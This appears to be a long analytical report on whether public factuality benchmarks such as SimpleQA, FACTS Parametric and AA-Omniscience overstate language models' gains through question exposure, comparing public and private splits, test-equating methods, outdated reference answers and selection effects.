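Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of the ImageNet drop to how Recht's team had matched the new images to the original ones. The team had chosen new images according to how readily people recognised the labelled object, but each image had only a few votes, so some of those selected looked easier than they were. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Anyone who matches factual questions by testing them on a few people or models faces the same problem.

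In 2020 John Miller and colleagues wrote four new versions of the reading test SQuAD. On new questions about Wikipedia articles, the source of the original test, they found no sign that years of reuse had inflated scores. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on questions about newspaper articles, 14.0 on those about Reddit posts and 17.4 on those about Amazon reviews. Changing the source therefore lowered scores far more than changing the questions. An auditor who compared SimpleQA with questions from different kinds of websites could mistake such a drop for evidence that SimpleQA scores were inflated.

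These results reduce the concern about hill-climbing, but they provide little evidence about leaked answers. The image models learned from fixed training sets, separate from the test images, so the test could affect them mainly through researchers' choices between models.

### Questions about recent or random facts

Tests of mathematics or programming can easily avoid leaked questions by using problems published after the model's training data ended, since a model can solve a problem it hasn't seen. Asking about later events doesn't work for a closed-book test of facts. If the training data ended in June, the model can't know who won an award in September, and its failure to answer doesn't show how well it learned earlier facts.

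Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, get round this by giving the model a document that contains the answer. Their software creates the questions automatically:

1. It searches Wikidata, a public database, for a fact that changed after the model's training cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023.
2. It checks that the new value differs from the old one, in case a player has returned to a former club.
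3. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, and checks that its summary mentions both the player and the new club.
4. It writes a question from a template and supplies the article with it.

Human checkers judged 96.7% of AntiLeakBench's answers to the simplest type of question correct. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts from before and after their cutoffs, and scores commonly fell after the cutoff, which they interpret as a sign of likely contamination. But the software had also newly generated the questions about earlier facts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. A simpler explanation is that a model's memory agrees with the supplied article on an earlier fact and contradicts it on a later one. The multiple-choice version includes the outdated answer as an option, and models sometimes chose it. AntiLeakBench therefore tests whether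 models read carefully when a document contradicts what they remember, and it can't show how much of a closed-book gain is real.

Another approach is to draw questions at random each time from a very large collection of facts. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks people, companies, paintings and other subjects from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. For each subject, it chooses three facts at random and asks for a short overview that includes them, for example the occupation, birthplace and children of the actor Robin Williams. Because random draws may differ in difficulty, it adjusts the scores for how well known the subjects and facts are. *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, 2025) also includes tests with newly generated questions.

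Drawing questions at random from a database makes memorising a fixed answer key useless. A developer could still train a model on the entire database, but the model would then have learned the facts that the test samples. The score would be inflated only if readers took it as evidence of knowledge beyond that database.

The drawback is that software has to write the questions and mark the answers without anyone checking each one. In KGHaluBench, the check on whether a reply describes the right subject agreed with human judges 79% of the time, and the check on individual facts agreed 88% of the time. Errors of this size could hide a few points of inflation, especially if the marking favours one model's style. KGHaluBench also gives a model one point out of three for admitting that it doesn't know, so its scores partly reflect how willing a model is to abstain.

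### What a rebuilt SimpleQA would need

A fair new version of SimpleQA would consist of new questions about facts from before the benchmark's release in October 2024, drawn from the same kinds of pages in the same proportions as the original questions. Suppose an auditor wants to check the 17.6-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. Questions about events between the two models' training cutoffs would favour the newer model, even if it had learned nothing else.

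The filtering would be harder to reproduce, because it depended on which questions particular models got wrong. An auditor without access to those models would probably end up with an easier or harder set. Haimes and colleagues would probably have had this problem if they had tried to rebuild TruthfulQA's filtered questions. The filtering for FACTS Parametric would be easier to reproduce, because anyone can still run the five models it used.

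Difficulty would be easier to check for SimpleQA than it was for TruthfulQA. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out a few months before SimpleQA, can still be downloaded, and is much better at answering factual questions than GPT-NeoX was. If it scored about the same on 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions, there would be much less reason to suspect the new ones were harder.

A newly written question set would stay unexposed for only a limited time. To test AI companies' models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the companies the GSM1k problems, and they held back a few more in case those leaked. They promised to publish the whole test by June 2025. Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset is now on the hosting site Hugging Face, so future developers may train on it, as earlier ones may have trained on GSM8K.

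### Reference answers that go out of date

Comparisons between old and new questions can also mislead because the old answers are out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 benchmark whose answer for the most populous country is still China, although India has overtaken it. They used a language model to find time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, a calculation one of the paper's reviewers suggested.

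| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues objected that the last column understates the problem, because models' correct answers to time-sensitive questions are regularly marked wrong. That is a good reason to study those questions separately. But published scores cover the whole benchmark, so the reviewer's figures are more useful for interpreting them.

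The figures are probably too high. Human checkers found that about 10% of the answers from the web search were wrong, and a wrong answer will usually look like a change in the facts. BoolQ's figure is especially hard to believe because the dataset has only yes/no questions. 64% of its time-sensitive answers would have to have flipped, while picking new answers at random would flip only about half.

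Outdated reference answers can still distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 23.1% of TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, or about 4.5% of the whole benchmark. Meta's Llama 3 8B lost only 1.6% of the benchmark this way, so the model that gave more current answers was penalized by about 3 points more. Such errors understate progress and can partly offset the inflation from leaked questions.

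*DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering language models, reports that TruthfulQA's makers have since removed outdated questions, reducing the total from 817 to 791. They also added a simpler multiple-choice format with one right and one wrong answer, which they recommend over the original. Scores in this format aren't comparable with older ones, because random guessing gets half the questions right on average.

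For *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), researchers checked all 817 TruthfulQA questions against sources such as government agencies and changed 238 entries. Some reference answers were outdated, and others were incomplete, so a correct reply could count as wrong. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, also reports wrong and outdated answers in TruthfulQA. SimpleQA should have less trouble with outdated answers because its questions were chosen to have answers that stay the same over time.

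Outdated benchmark answers can help auditors detect memorisation. A model trained on recent text should answer that India is now the most populous country. If it answers "China", and repeats the benchmark's outdated answers to many other questions, it may have memorised them. But the same outdated facts also appear on old web pages, so an auditor would need to check whether the model is right about other facts that changed at around the same time but never appeared in the benchmark.

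## Public and private halves of the same benchmark

If a benchmark maker divides the questions at random and publishes only one part, the two parts should be equally hard, apart from chance differences. The maker therefore doesn't have to match new questions to old ones in difficulty. If later models do clearly better on the public part, exposure is the likely reason.

Models that developers finished before publication show how much luck contributed. They can't have learned from a copy that nobody had published yet, so any gap in their scores has another cause and serves as a baseline. If P is a model's accuracy on the public part and Q its accuracy on the private part, then

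effect of exposure = (P − Q for the newer model) − (P − Q for the older model)

Suppose an older model scores 61% on the public questions and 59% on the private ones, and its successor scores 75% and 68%. The successor gained 14 points on the public questions but only 9 on the private ones, so about 5 points of its public score probably come from exposure.

Comparing scores on the public and private halves can't detect gains from format practice, guessing or extra training on the sources the benchmark uses most, because these raise both scores. The parallel form in the 1991 school district had the same limitation.

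### FACTS Parametric

For each model on FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues give only the average of its scores on the 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions, which hides any gap between the two. A model with 76% on both halves gets the same average as one with 84% on the public half and 68% on the private half. Cheng and colleagues also don't explain how they assigned questions to the halves, so comparing the two scores requires a baseline in case one half was easier from the start.

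The models in the launch paper could provide that baseline, because developers had finished them before the questions were published. Publication therefore can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% at launch and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 63.2%. But Google built both the benchmark and these two models, and outsiders can't check whether the model developers had seen the questions.

Checking whether publication has inflated scores since then requires separate public and private scores for models released after December 2025. An auditor who has only the headline score H can estimate them by running the model on the public half to get its public score P. Since H is the average of the public and private scores, the private score is 2H − P and the gap is 2(P − H). If a model has a headline score of 80% and answers 83% of the public questions correctly, its private score is 77% and the gap is 6 points.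 This calculation also doubles any error in P, so if the auditor's judge scores the model one point higher than the official judge would, the gap will look two points larger. The auditor should therefore copy the official setup, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every reply three times.

For a model with accuracy p on two halves of n questions each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

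At 76% accuracy and 1,052 questions per half, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the halves is just under 3.7 points. Subtracting an older model's gap raises the margin to about 4 points if the older model scores 63% and the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions. If exposure raised accuracy on leaked questions by 25 points, as in the *CleanScore* experiment, the effect would be obvious if most of the public half had leaked. A gain of 2 points, which is what remained in OLMo-7B after further training, would be too small to distinguish from chance.

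Finding no gap would still be useful, because it would mean that exposure had probably raised the public score by less than 4 points and the headline score by less than 2, a small effect compared with the 13 points between the two Gemini models.

### The public tenth of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience started with 600 public questions and 5,400 private ones. For a model with 39% accuracy, the margin of error on the gap between public and private scores is about 4.1 points, nearly all of it due to the small public set. Exposure of the public questions would affect the headline score much less than it would on FACTS Parametric. If exposure raised a model's public score by 20 points, its score on the full set would rise by only 2 points, compared with 10 on FACTS.

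Jackson and colleagues matched the public questions to the full set's mix of topics and sampled them so that models scored about the same on both sets, as their chart shows. This makes the public set more representative than a simple random sample, but it also makes the launch models a poor baseline, because the selection itself kept the gaps between their public and full-set scores small. Later models played no part in the selection, so their gaps will probably vary more even if no questions have leaked, and an auditor could mistake that extra variation for a sign of exposure. Older models that weren't used for the matching would make a fairer baseline.

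When Artificial Analysis dropped the easiest questions in October 2026, it may have removed some evidence of exposure, because a public question can become easy when models memorise it.

### How large a gap can be without exposure

Benchmarks of other abilities better show how public and private scores differ in practice. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe a set of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, 615 public and 205 private. They tested 22 models in 47 configurations, mostly different settings for how long a model reasons. They did this before releasing any of the problems, so all of their gaps between public and private scores are baselines.

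Patel and colleagues report an ability score that accounts for how hard each problem is, instead of a percentage. The configurations span about 3 units on this scale, and more reasoning raised several models' scores by 0.6 to 0.9 units. They estimated each configuration's ability once from the public problems and once from the private ones. The median gap between the two estimates was 0.13 units, and about one configuration in twenty had a gap above 0.45.

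These gaps are larger than expected from the reported margins of error. The 95% interval for most models' overall scores is about ±0.05. If all the problems are equally informative, two standard errors of the gap should be about 0.12. Patel and colleagues plan to flag any future model whose gap exceeds two standard errors, but by this calculation their rule would flag more than half of the configurations they tested, none of which had seen any of the problems. In an appendix, they describe the median gap as well below one standard error, which doesn't fit the intervals in their main results.

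The formula probably understates the standard error. It treats several judges' marks for the same answer as independent evidence, and it doesn't account for some models being better at some problems than at others. The measured gaps are a more realistic guide. By that standard, a later model would need a gap of more than about 0.45 to stand out, roughly half the largest gains from extra reasoning.

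### MCP-Atlas and its uneven gaps

The largest gaps come from a test of how well models use software tools. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 tasks that require live tools such as search engines and databases, split at random into 500 public and 500 private tasks. The gap between public and private scores ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5, the only model that did better on the private tasks, to +9.6 for one of OpenAI's models.

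| Developer | Models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | +8.4 points |
| Google | 4 | +5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 6 | +4.8 points |
| Developers of open models | 3 | +3.8 points |

Across these 19 models, the average gap is just under 6 points. For a single model with a typical pass rate of 65%, a random split would produce a gap of at most about 6 points 95% of the time. The average over many models should vary less than that, unless they all pass exactly the same tasks. An unlucky split therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

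All six OpenAI models have gaps of at least 7 points, but that doesn't establish that they had the most exposure. One of the six is o3 Pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025. If the public tasks came out after that, o3 Pro can't have learned them in training, and its gap would be close to what the other five would show without exposure. The explanation would then be that the public tasks suit OpenAI's models better. The six gaps also aren't independent evidence, because models from one developer often succeed and fail on the same tasks.

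Even an old model could benefit from publication, because the models could search the web during the test. They might have found the public release, which includes the reference answers and a working solution for every task. Bandi and colleagues don't report that this happened, but the possibility makes older models a less reliable baseline for tool-use tests than for closed-book tests such as FACTS Parametric.

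Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate and explicitly decline to call them evidence of contamination. They are right, because they don't compare models from before and after the public tasks were released.

### What a high correlation can't show

Benchmark makers often report the correlation between public and private scores instead of the gap between them. GIM's correlation is about 0.97. Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) built *GreekMMLU* from 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university and professional exams. They withheld 4,948 questions, about 23% of each subject, and found a correlation above 0.998 between average scores on the public and private parts.

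A correlation measures whether models that do well on one part also do well on the other. Adding the same number of points to every public score doesn't change the correlation. If four models score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on private questions and 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on public ones, the correlation is 1, even though every public score is 10 points higher.

A correlation can also be high when one model's public score is inflated. Suppose 47 models have private scores spread evenly between 30% and 90%, and their public scores are identical except for one model's, which is 10 points too high. The correlation is still above 0.99. The models tested on GreekMMLU score from near chance to 93%, and differences of a few points barely affect a correlation across such a wide range. GreekMMLU has so many questions that the margin of error on the gap between a model's public and private scores would be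 only about 1.3 points at 80% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues could therefore have measured the gaps precisely, but they report only the correlations.

Their private questions also weren't entirely private. The team collected all the questions from public exam websites, many in formats such as PDF, which they argue developers' web crawlers usually skip. If a crawler did collect them, it could have collected both parts equally, leaving no gap between scores on the two.

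GIM's ability scores can hide inflation that all models share, because the method estimates each problem's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model had memorised the public problems, those problems would look easy, and the ability scores from the public and private parts would still agree. Patel and colleagues avoided this by estimating the difficulties before publication. As long as they keep those estimates fixed, they can detect a rise that all later models share. They plan to recalibrate the benchmark after removing any problems that models have memorised, but if they include exposed models in the recalibration, they might no longer be able to detect such a rise.

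### Private benchmarks and saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark's scores no longer separate the best models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them and no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, and concluded that hiding test data doesn't appear to prevent it. Patel and colleagues cite the study as finding that private test sets offer "no protection", though they rely on one themselves to detect contamination.

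Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out even a large benefit from privacy. If privacy halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, which would look the same as no effect.

A more basic problem is that saturation and inflation are different things. Akhtar and colleagues calculate their index from the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅:

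saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between the two scores. Its calculation uses the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. The index approaches 1 when the top five models are close together. The table applies the formula to an imaginary benchmark with 1,000 questions.

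| | Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 80% | 76% | 0.86 |
| Exposure adds 10 points to all five models | 90% | 86% | 0.79 |
| Exposure adds 10 points to the best model only | 90% | 76% | 0.10 |

Inflating all five scores by 10 points hardly changes the index. Inflating only the best one makes the benchmark look far less saturated, because it widens the gap between the exposed model and the others. A private benchmark could therefore prevent inflation completely and still score higher on this index than a public one whose questions have leaked.

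Top models' scores can also converge because the models have all mastered the task, whether or not the questions are secret. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say their analysis doesn't directly identify what causes saturation. Their results are useful for deciding when to replace a benchmark, but they provide no evidence on whether keeping questions private prevents inflated scores.

### How private questions leak during testing

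Testing a model can expose a benchmark's private questions to the model's developer. Evaluators can run downloadable models on their own computers, but companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers. To test one, an evaluator has to send the private questions to those servers. A single run of FACTS Parametric sends all 1,052 of its private questions.

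The developer receives the questions without the answers, but this is a weak safeguard for factual questions. Wikipedia contains the answer to every FACTS Parametric question, and Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the reference answers using a search tool before people checked them. A developer who kept the questions could produce answers the same way.

The judge is a more direct route for exposure, because it needs the reference answer to grade a reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges FACTS Parametric, and another Gemini model judges AA-Omniscience. Evaluators who run these judges on Google's servers send Google the private questions and answers, whichever company's model they are testing. Jackson and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the AA-Omniscience questions. For MCP-Atlas, judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all graded the private tasks against the reference answers.

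None of these papers reports that a developer misused the questions. Patel and colleagues state that their agreements with the companies forbid training on the data. Outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance, and the agreements may not stop a developer from using the questions to choose between versions of a model. Running a downloadable judge on the evaluator's own computers would at least keep the answers private. Patel and colleagues compared five judges, including Google's downloadable Gemma 4 31B, and found that all five ranked the models almost identically.

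A large gap between the public and private scores can be evidence of exposure, but a small gap is reassuring only if the private questions have stayed private. If a developer has learned from both parts of the benchmark, both scores will rise and the gap will stay small.

Benchmark makers could check for such leaks by splitting the private questions again and leaving one part unused for a year or two. If new models then did better on the questions evaluators had already sent out than on the unused ones, the private half would have leaked. Splitting the private half of FACTS Parametric would leave 526 questions in each part, and at 76% accuracy the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about 5 points.

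## Linking scores across different factuality benchmarks

The original SimpleQA has no private half, and outsiders see only one averaged score for the two halves of FACTS Parametric. An auditor can still compare a model's gain on a public benchmark with its gain on another benchmark released after the model was trained. If the first gain is real, a similar gain should appear on the second benchmark. But benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a ten-point gain on one isn't necessarily equivalent to a ten-point gain on another.

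Exam boards have the same problem, because they write new questions every year but have to hold all candidates to the same standard. They solve it by equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions of an exam comparable. Strictly, equating works only for versions with the same content. When tests differ more, as the American SAT and ACT admission tests do, specialists call the adjustment linking, and the result depends partly on whose scores they use. Comparisons between factuality benchmarks are links in this weaker sense, since SimpleQA covers mostly trivia and AA-Omniscience mostly professional knowledge.

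### How equating works

In a random-groups design, an exam board hands out forms X and Y at random, so that two large groups of similar ability each take one. If the average is 60% on X and 55% on Y, then Y is about 5 points harder. Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. It treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from the average of their form:

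y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here μ is a form's average score and σ is its standard deviation. If X has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and Y has an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 12 points, then a score of 70% on X is one standard deviation above average and corresponds to 67% on Y.

Exam boards often can't give the old and new forms of an exam to groups of similar ability, because this year's candidates may be better than last year's. They then use a common-item design, in which the new form repeats some questions from the old one, called anchor items. If this year's candidates do better on the anchor items, the board concludes that they are more able, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to the difficulty of the forms.

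### What an exposed anchor does

Suppose older language models score 50% on an old form and 50% on its anchors. Newer models take a new form and score 55% on its fresh questions. The table shows two versions of this example. In the right-hand column, a quarter of the anchors have leaked, and each leaked anchor has become 40 points easier for the newer models.

| | Anchors secure | A quarter of the anchors leaked |
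|---|---|---|
| Newer models' score on the anchors | 60% | 70% |
| Apparent improvement since the older models | 10 points | 20 points |
| Expected score on the old form | 60% | 70% |
| Actual score on the fresh questions | 55% | 55% |
| Points added to make up for a harder form | 5 | 15 |

The leak makes the new form look 15 points harder than the old one, when it is only 5 points harder. Every score the evaluator converts is then 10 points too high, even if the fresh questions stayed secret and the model never saw a leaked question. In this simple method, the error equals the share of anchors that leaked times the average gain on each leaked anchor.

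### Item response theory

Large testing programmes usually equate with item response theory, which describes each question separately. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, someone one unit abler has a 73% chance. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), which equal a(θ − b).

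The zero point and the unit of ability are arbitrary, so two forms analysed separately give results on different scales. Anchors connect them. An evaluator estimates each anchor's difficulty twice, once from each group's answers, and finds the numbers A and B that bring the two sets of difficulties into line:

A = σ(b_old) / σ(b_new), B = μ(b_old) − A · μ(b_new)

An ability θ estimated from the new form becomes Aθ + B on the old scale. If A is 1, B is the average amount by which the anchors have become easier, which counts as improvement in the test-takers under this method. Leaked anchors therefore raise B, which is added to every score.

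Patel and colleagues use a version of this model for GIM, their benchmark of reasoning problems. Because replies can earn partial credit, they convert each score to log-odds and add a term for the judge's leniency. Their five judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, but after this correction, any single judge ranked each model within three places of its rank with all five. The method can also exclude attempts that returned no usable reply. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting failed this way in 2.3% of attempts, and counting these as wrong would have ranked it below its next lower setting.

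Patel and colleagues also removed each of 47 model configurations in turn, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and scored the one left out. Its estimated ability changed by at most 0.063 units on a scale where the models span about 3. So fixed item parameters can place a new model accurately if the items are as hard for it as for the models used to calibrate them, which is no longer true once the new model has been exposed to the questions.

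### Finding and dropping anchors that drift

An anchor drifts if its difficulty changes relative to the other anchors. Exam boards check for this before they equate, commonly with a procedure like this:

1. Estimate each anchor's difficulty from the old group and from the new group, and subtract to see how much easier it has become.
2. Find the median change and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the spread of the middle half of the changes.
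3. For each anchor, calculate z = (change − median) / (0.74 × IQR). The factor 0.74 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation.
4. Drop anchors with a z beyond a chosen limit, such as 1.96 in either direction, and equate again with the rest.

In an example with ten anchors, eight have become easier by 0.3 to 0.7 units, as one would expect if the newer models are better, and the other two by 1.4 and 1.7. The median change is 0.55 and the interquartile range is 0.3, so the two outliers have z values of 3.8 and 5.2, while no other anchor has a z value above 1.2. The evaluator would credit the newer models with 0.71 units of improvement using all ten anchors, but only 0.50 without the two outliers. Near 50% accuracy, that difference is about 5 percentage points.

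The procedure relies on most anchors being secure. If eight of the ten had leaked, the median would lie among the leaked ones, the two secure anchors would look like outliers, and an evaluator who followed the rule would discard them. A new form that used SimpleQA's questions as anchors would run this risk, so anchors from a private split are safer.

### Older models as the link

Auditors can also use older models in place of anchors, as in the comparison of public and private halves. In the following example, the older models finished training before the public form was published, and the later model was trained before the new form was published.

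| | Public form | New form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 48% | 44% | 4 points |
| Later model | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Gain | 22 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The older models' gap measures how much harder the new form is, so difficulty explains only 4 points of the later model's 12-point gap, leaving an excess of 8. Of the 22 points gained, 14 (64%) survive on the new form.

In log-odds, the later model gained 0.93 on the public form and 0.56 on the new one, so 61% of the gain survives. The choice of scale hardly matters here because all four scores are fairly close to 50%, but it matters a great deal when one form is much harder. Suppose the older models score 20% on the public form and 5% on the new one, and the later model scores 60% and 25%. In percentage points, the gain falls from 40 to 20, so half seems to be lost. In log-odds, the gains are 1.79 and 1.85, so the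 whole gain survives.

A difference in points makes sense if the harder form lowers every model's score by the same number of points, and log-odds make sense if every item discriminates equally well. An auditor can choose between the two scales by giving both forms to several older models of different ability and seeing on which scale the differences between those models match across the forms.

### Successive models on three benchmarks

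Nobody seems to have published such an audit for a factuality benchmark, but existing scores are enough for a rough one. The table below gives percentage accuracy. Most of the SimpleQA Verified scores come from Haas and colleagues, but those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro come from Google DeepMind (2025). The FACTS Parametric scores come from Cheng and colleagues, except the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

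For AA-Omniscience, the table uses the original 6,000 questions. Jackson and colleagues measured 39% for GPT-5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro must lie between them, because Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked it third for accuracy, just behind GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points ahead of Grok 4 (39%). That implies a score of 53%, but Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. The scores for GPT-5.5 and the two Claude Fable models also come from Artificial Analysis's later rankings.

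| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 63.2 | 36–39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1 | 76.4 | 53–56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 (different prompt) | 78.9 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 51.5 | – |
| o3 | 51.6 | 57.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 55.7 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 33.2 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 30.5 | – |
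| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 67 |

#### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

This pair is the best case because both models have scores on all three benchmarks and rarely decline to answer. SimpleQA's questions had been public for over a year when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, while the FACTS questions came out three weeks after the release. The choice of scale affects how much of the gain on the public set also appears on FACTS. Google DeepMind prefers to report the share of errors that the newer model eliminated.

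| Measure of the gain | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | Share recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 17.6 | 13.2 | 75% |
| Log-odds | 0.77 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Share of errors eliminated | 39% | 36% | 93% |

Most of the gain recurs on any of these measures. But Google made both models and both benchmarks, and its researchers had the FACTS questions before publication. Those questions also reflect what many users look up, so a model trained on popular queries could do well on FACTS even if its developer had not seen any of the questions.

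AA-Omniscience is better evidence because an independent company made it. It launched on 16 November 2025, two days before Gemini 3 Pro's release date as given by the research group Epoch AI, which was far too late for the published questions to have entered the model's training. Gemini 3 Pro gained between 14 and 20 points on this benchmark, compared with 17.6 on SimpleQA Verified. In log-odds, between three quarters and all of the SimpleQA Verified gain also appears on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro therefore almost certainly knows or recalls more facts than its predecessor, and exposure can't account for most of its rise on SimpleQA Verified.

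The main doubt is about how Artificial Analysis chose the questions. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many leading developers to make sure the set was hard enough. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of those models, its score is artificially low and its successor's gain is overstated.

#### Gains since then

The newest models have kept improving on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 31 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5.5 scores 18 points higher than GPT-5. Memorising the 600 public questions can add at most 10 points, so it cannot explain all of either gain.

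Still, the top scores on the public set have risen faster. The best score on SimpleQA Verified is now 94%, according to Epoch AI, which is 22 points above Gemini 3 Pro. On the original AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 is only 11 points above Gemini 3 Pro. In log-odds, the gains are 1.80 and 0.47, respectively.

This comparison is much weaker than the one between the two Gemini models. Epoch gives the 94% without naming the model, which may be newer than Claude Fable 5.1, and suspects one model on its list, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, of contamination. Epoch also tells models to guess, whereas Artificial Analysis encourages them to admit ignorance, but this difference cannot explain the whole gap. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 67% and net score of 43 imply that it answered 24% of the questions incorrectly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Even if it had got all of those 9% right,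 its accuracy would have been only 76%.

Exposure could explain the faster rise on the public set. So could a difference in content, if models have learned most of the encyclopedia facts in SimpleQA but not the specialist details in AA-Omniscience. Only testing models on new questions similar to SimpleQA's would distinguish these explanations.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

OpenAI's models give a less favourable result than Google's. From GPT-4.1 to o3, accuracy rose by 11.8 points on SimpleQA Verified but by only 5.5 points on FACTS Parametric. Neither model declined more than 4% of the questions on either test, so abstention doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how Haas and colleagues selected their questions.

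Suppose two models each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 75% of them. A benchmark maker keeps only the questions that model A failed, so A now scores about zero. Model B scores 25%, because it correctly answered 12.5% of the pool that A got wrong, which is a quarter of A's failures. If B is the newer model, this selection creates the appearance of 25 points of progress, although the two models are equally accurate on the full pool.

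Real benchmarks use milder filters. When Haas and colleagues cut down the original SimpleQA, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and finally discarded questions that all the leading models solved. They used the same judge to score 13 models on both the original and reduced sets, so the effect of the filtering can be measured. The table gives F1 scores. Those for the original set were calculated from the differences they report.

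| | Original SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 12.1 | 17.4 |

GPT-4o, which was used to choose the questions for SimpleQA Verified, scored 3.5 points lower there than on the original set, while GPT-5, which was not used, scored 1.8 points higher. The apparent progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore about 5 points larger on SimpleQA Verified, even though its questions all come from the original set. Corrections to the reference answers may have contributed, since they help stronger models slightly more. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored about 4 points lower on the new set, probably because they share many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes.

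The gain in F1 from GPT-4.1 to o3 is 12.0 points on SimpleQA Verified, 9.1 on the original SimpleQA and 5.1 on FACTS Parametric. So question selection and corrected answers in SimpleQA Verified account for about 3 of the 7 points by which its gain exceeds the gain on FACTS. The other 4 could come from exposure of the questions, from the different content of FACTS, or partly from chance.

This problem is smaller for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on both versions of SimpleQA. Cheng and colleagues filtered FACTS Parametric with five freely downloadable models so that the selection would not put any commercial model on their leaderboard at a disadvantage. But it will still disadvantage a commercial model that makes the same mistakes as those five.

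### Changed prompts, versions and tools

#### Epoch's instruction to guess

Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself, and on 27 August 2026 it changed the prompt. It now follows every question with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks the model for its single best guess. Epoch AI chose this instruction after working with Generality Labs to test nine such instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models.

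Given the bare question, the models declined to answer at very different rates: 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the instruction, the average rate among the models Epoch retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired all its older scores.

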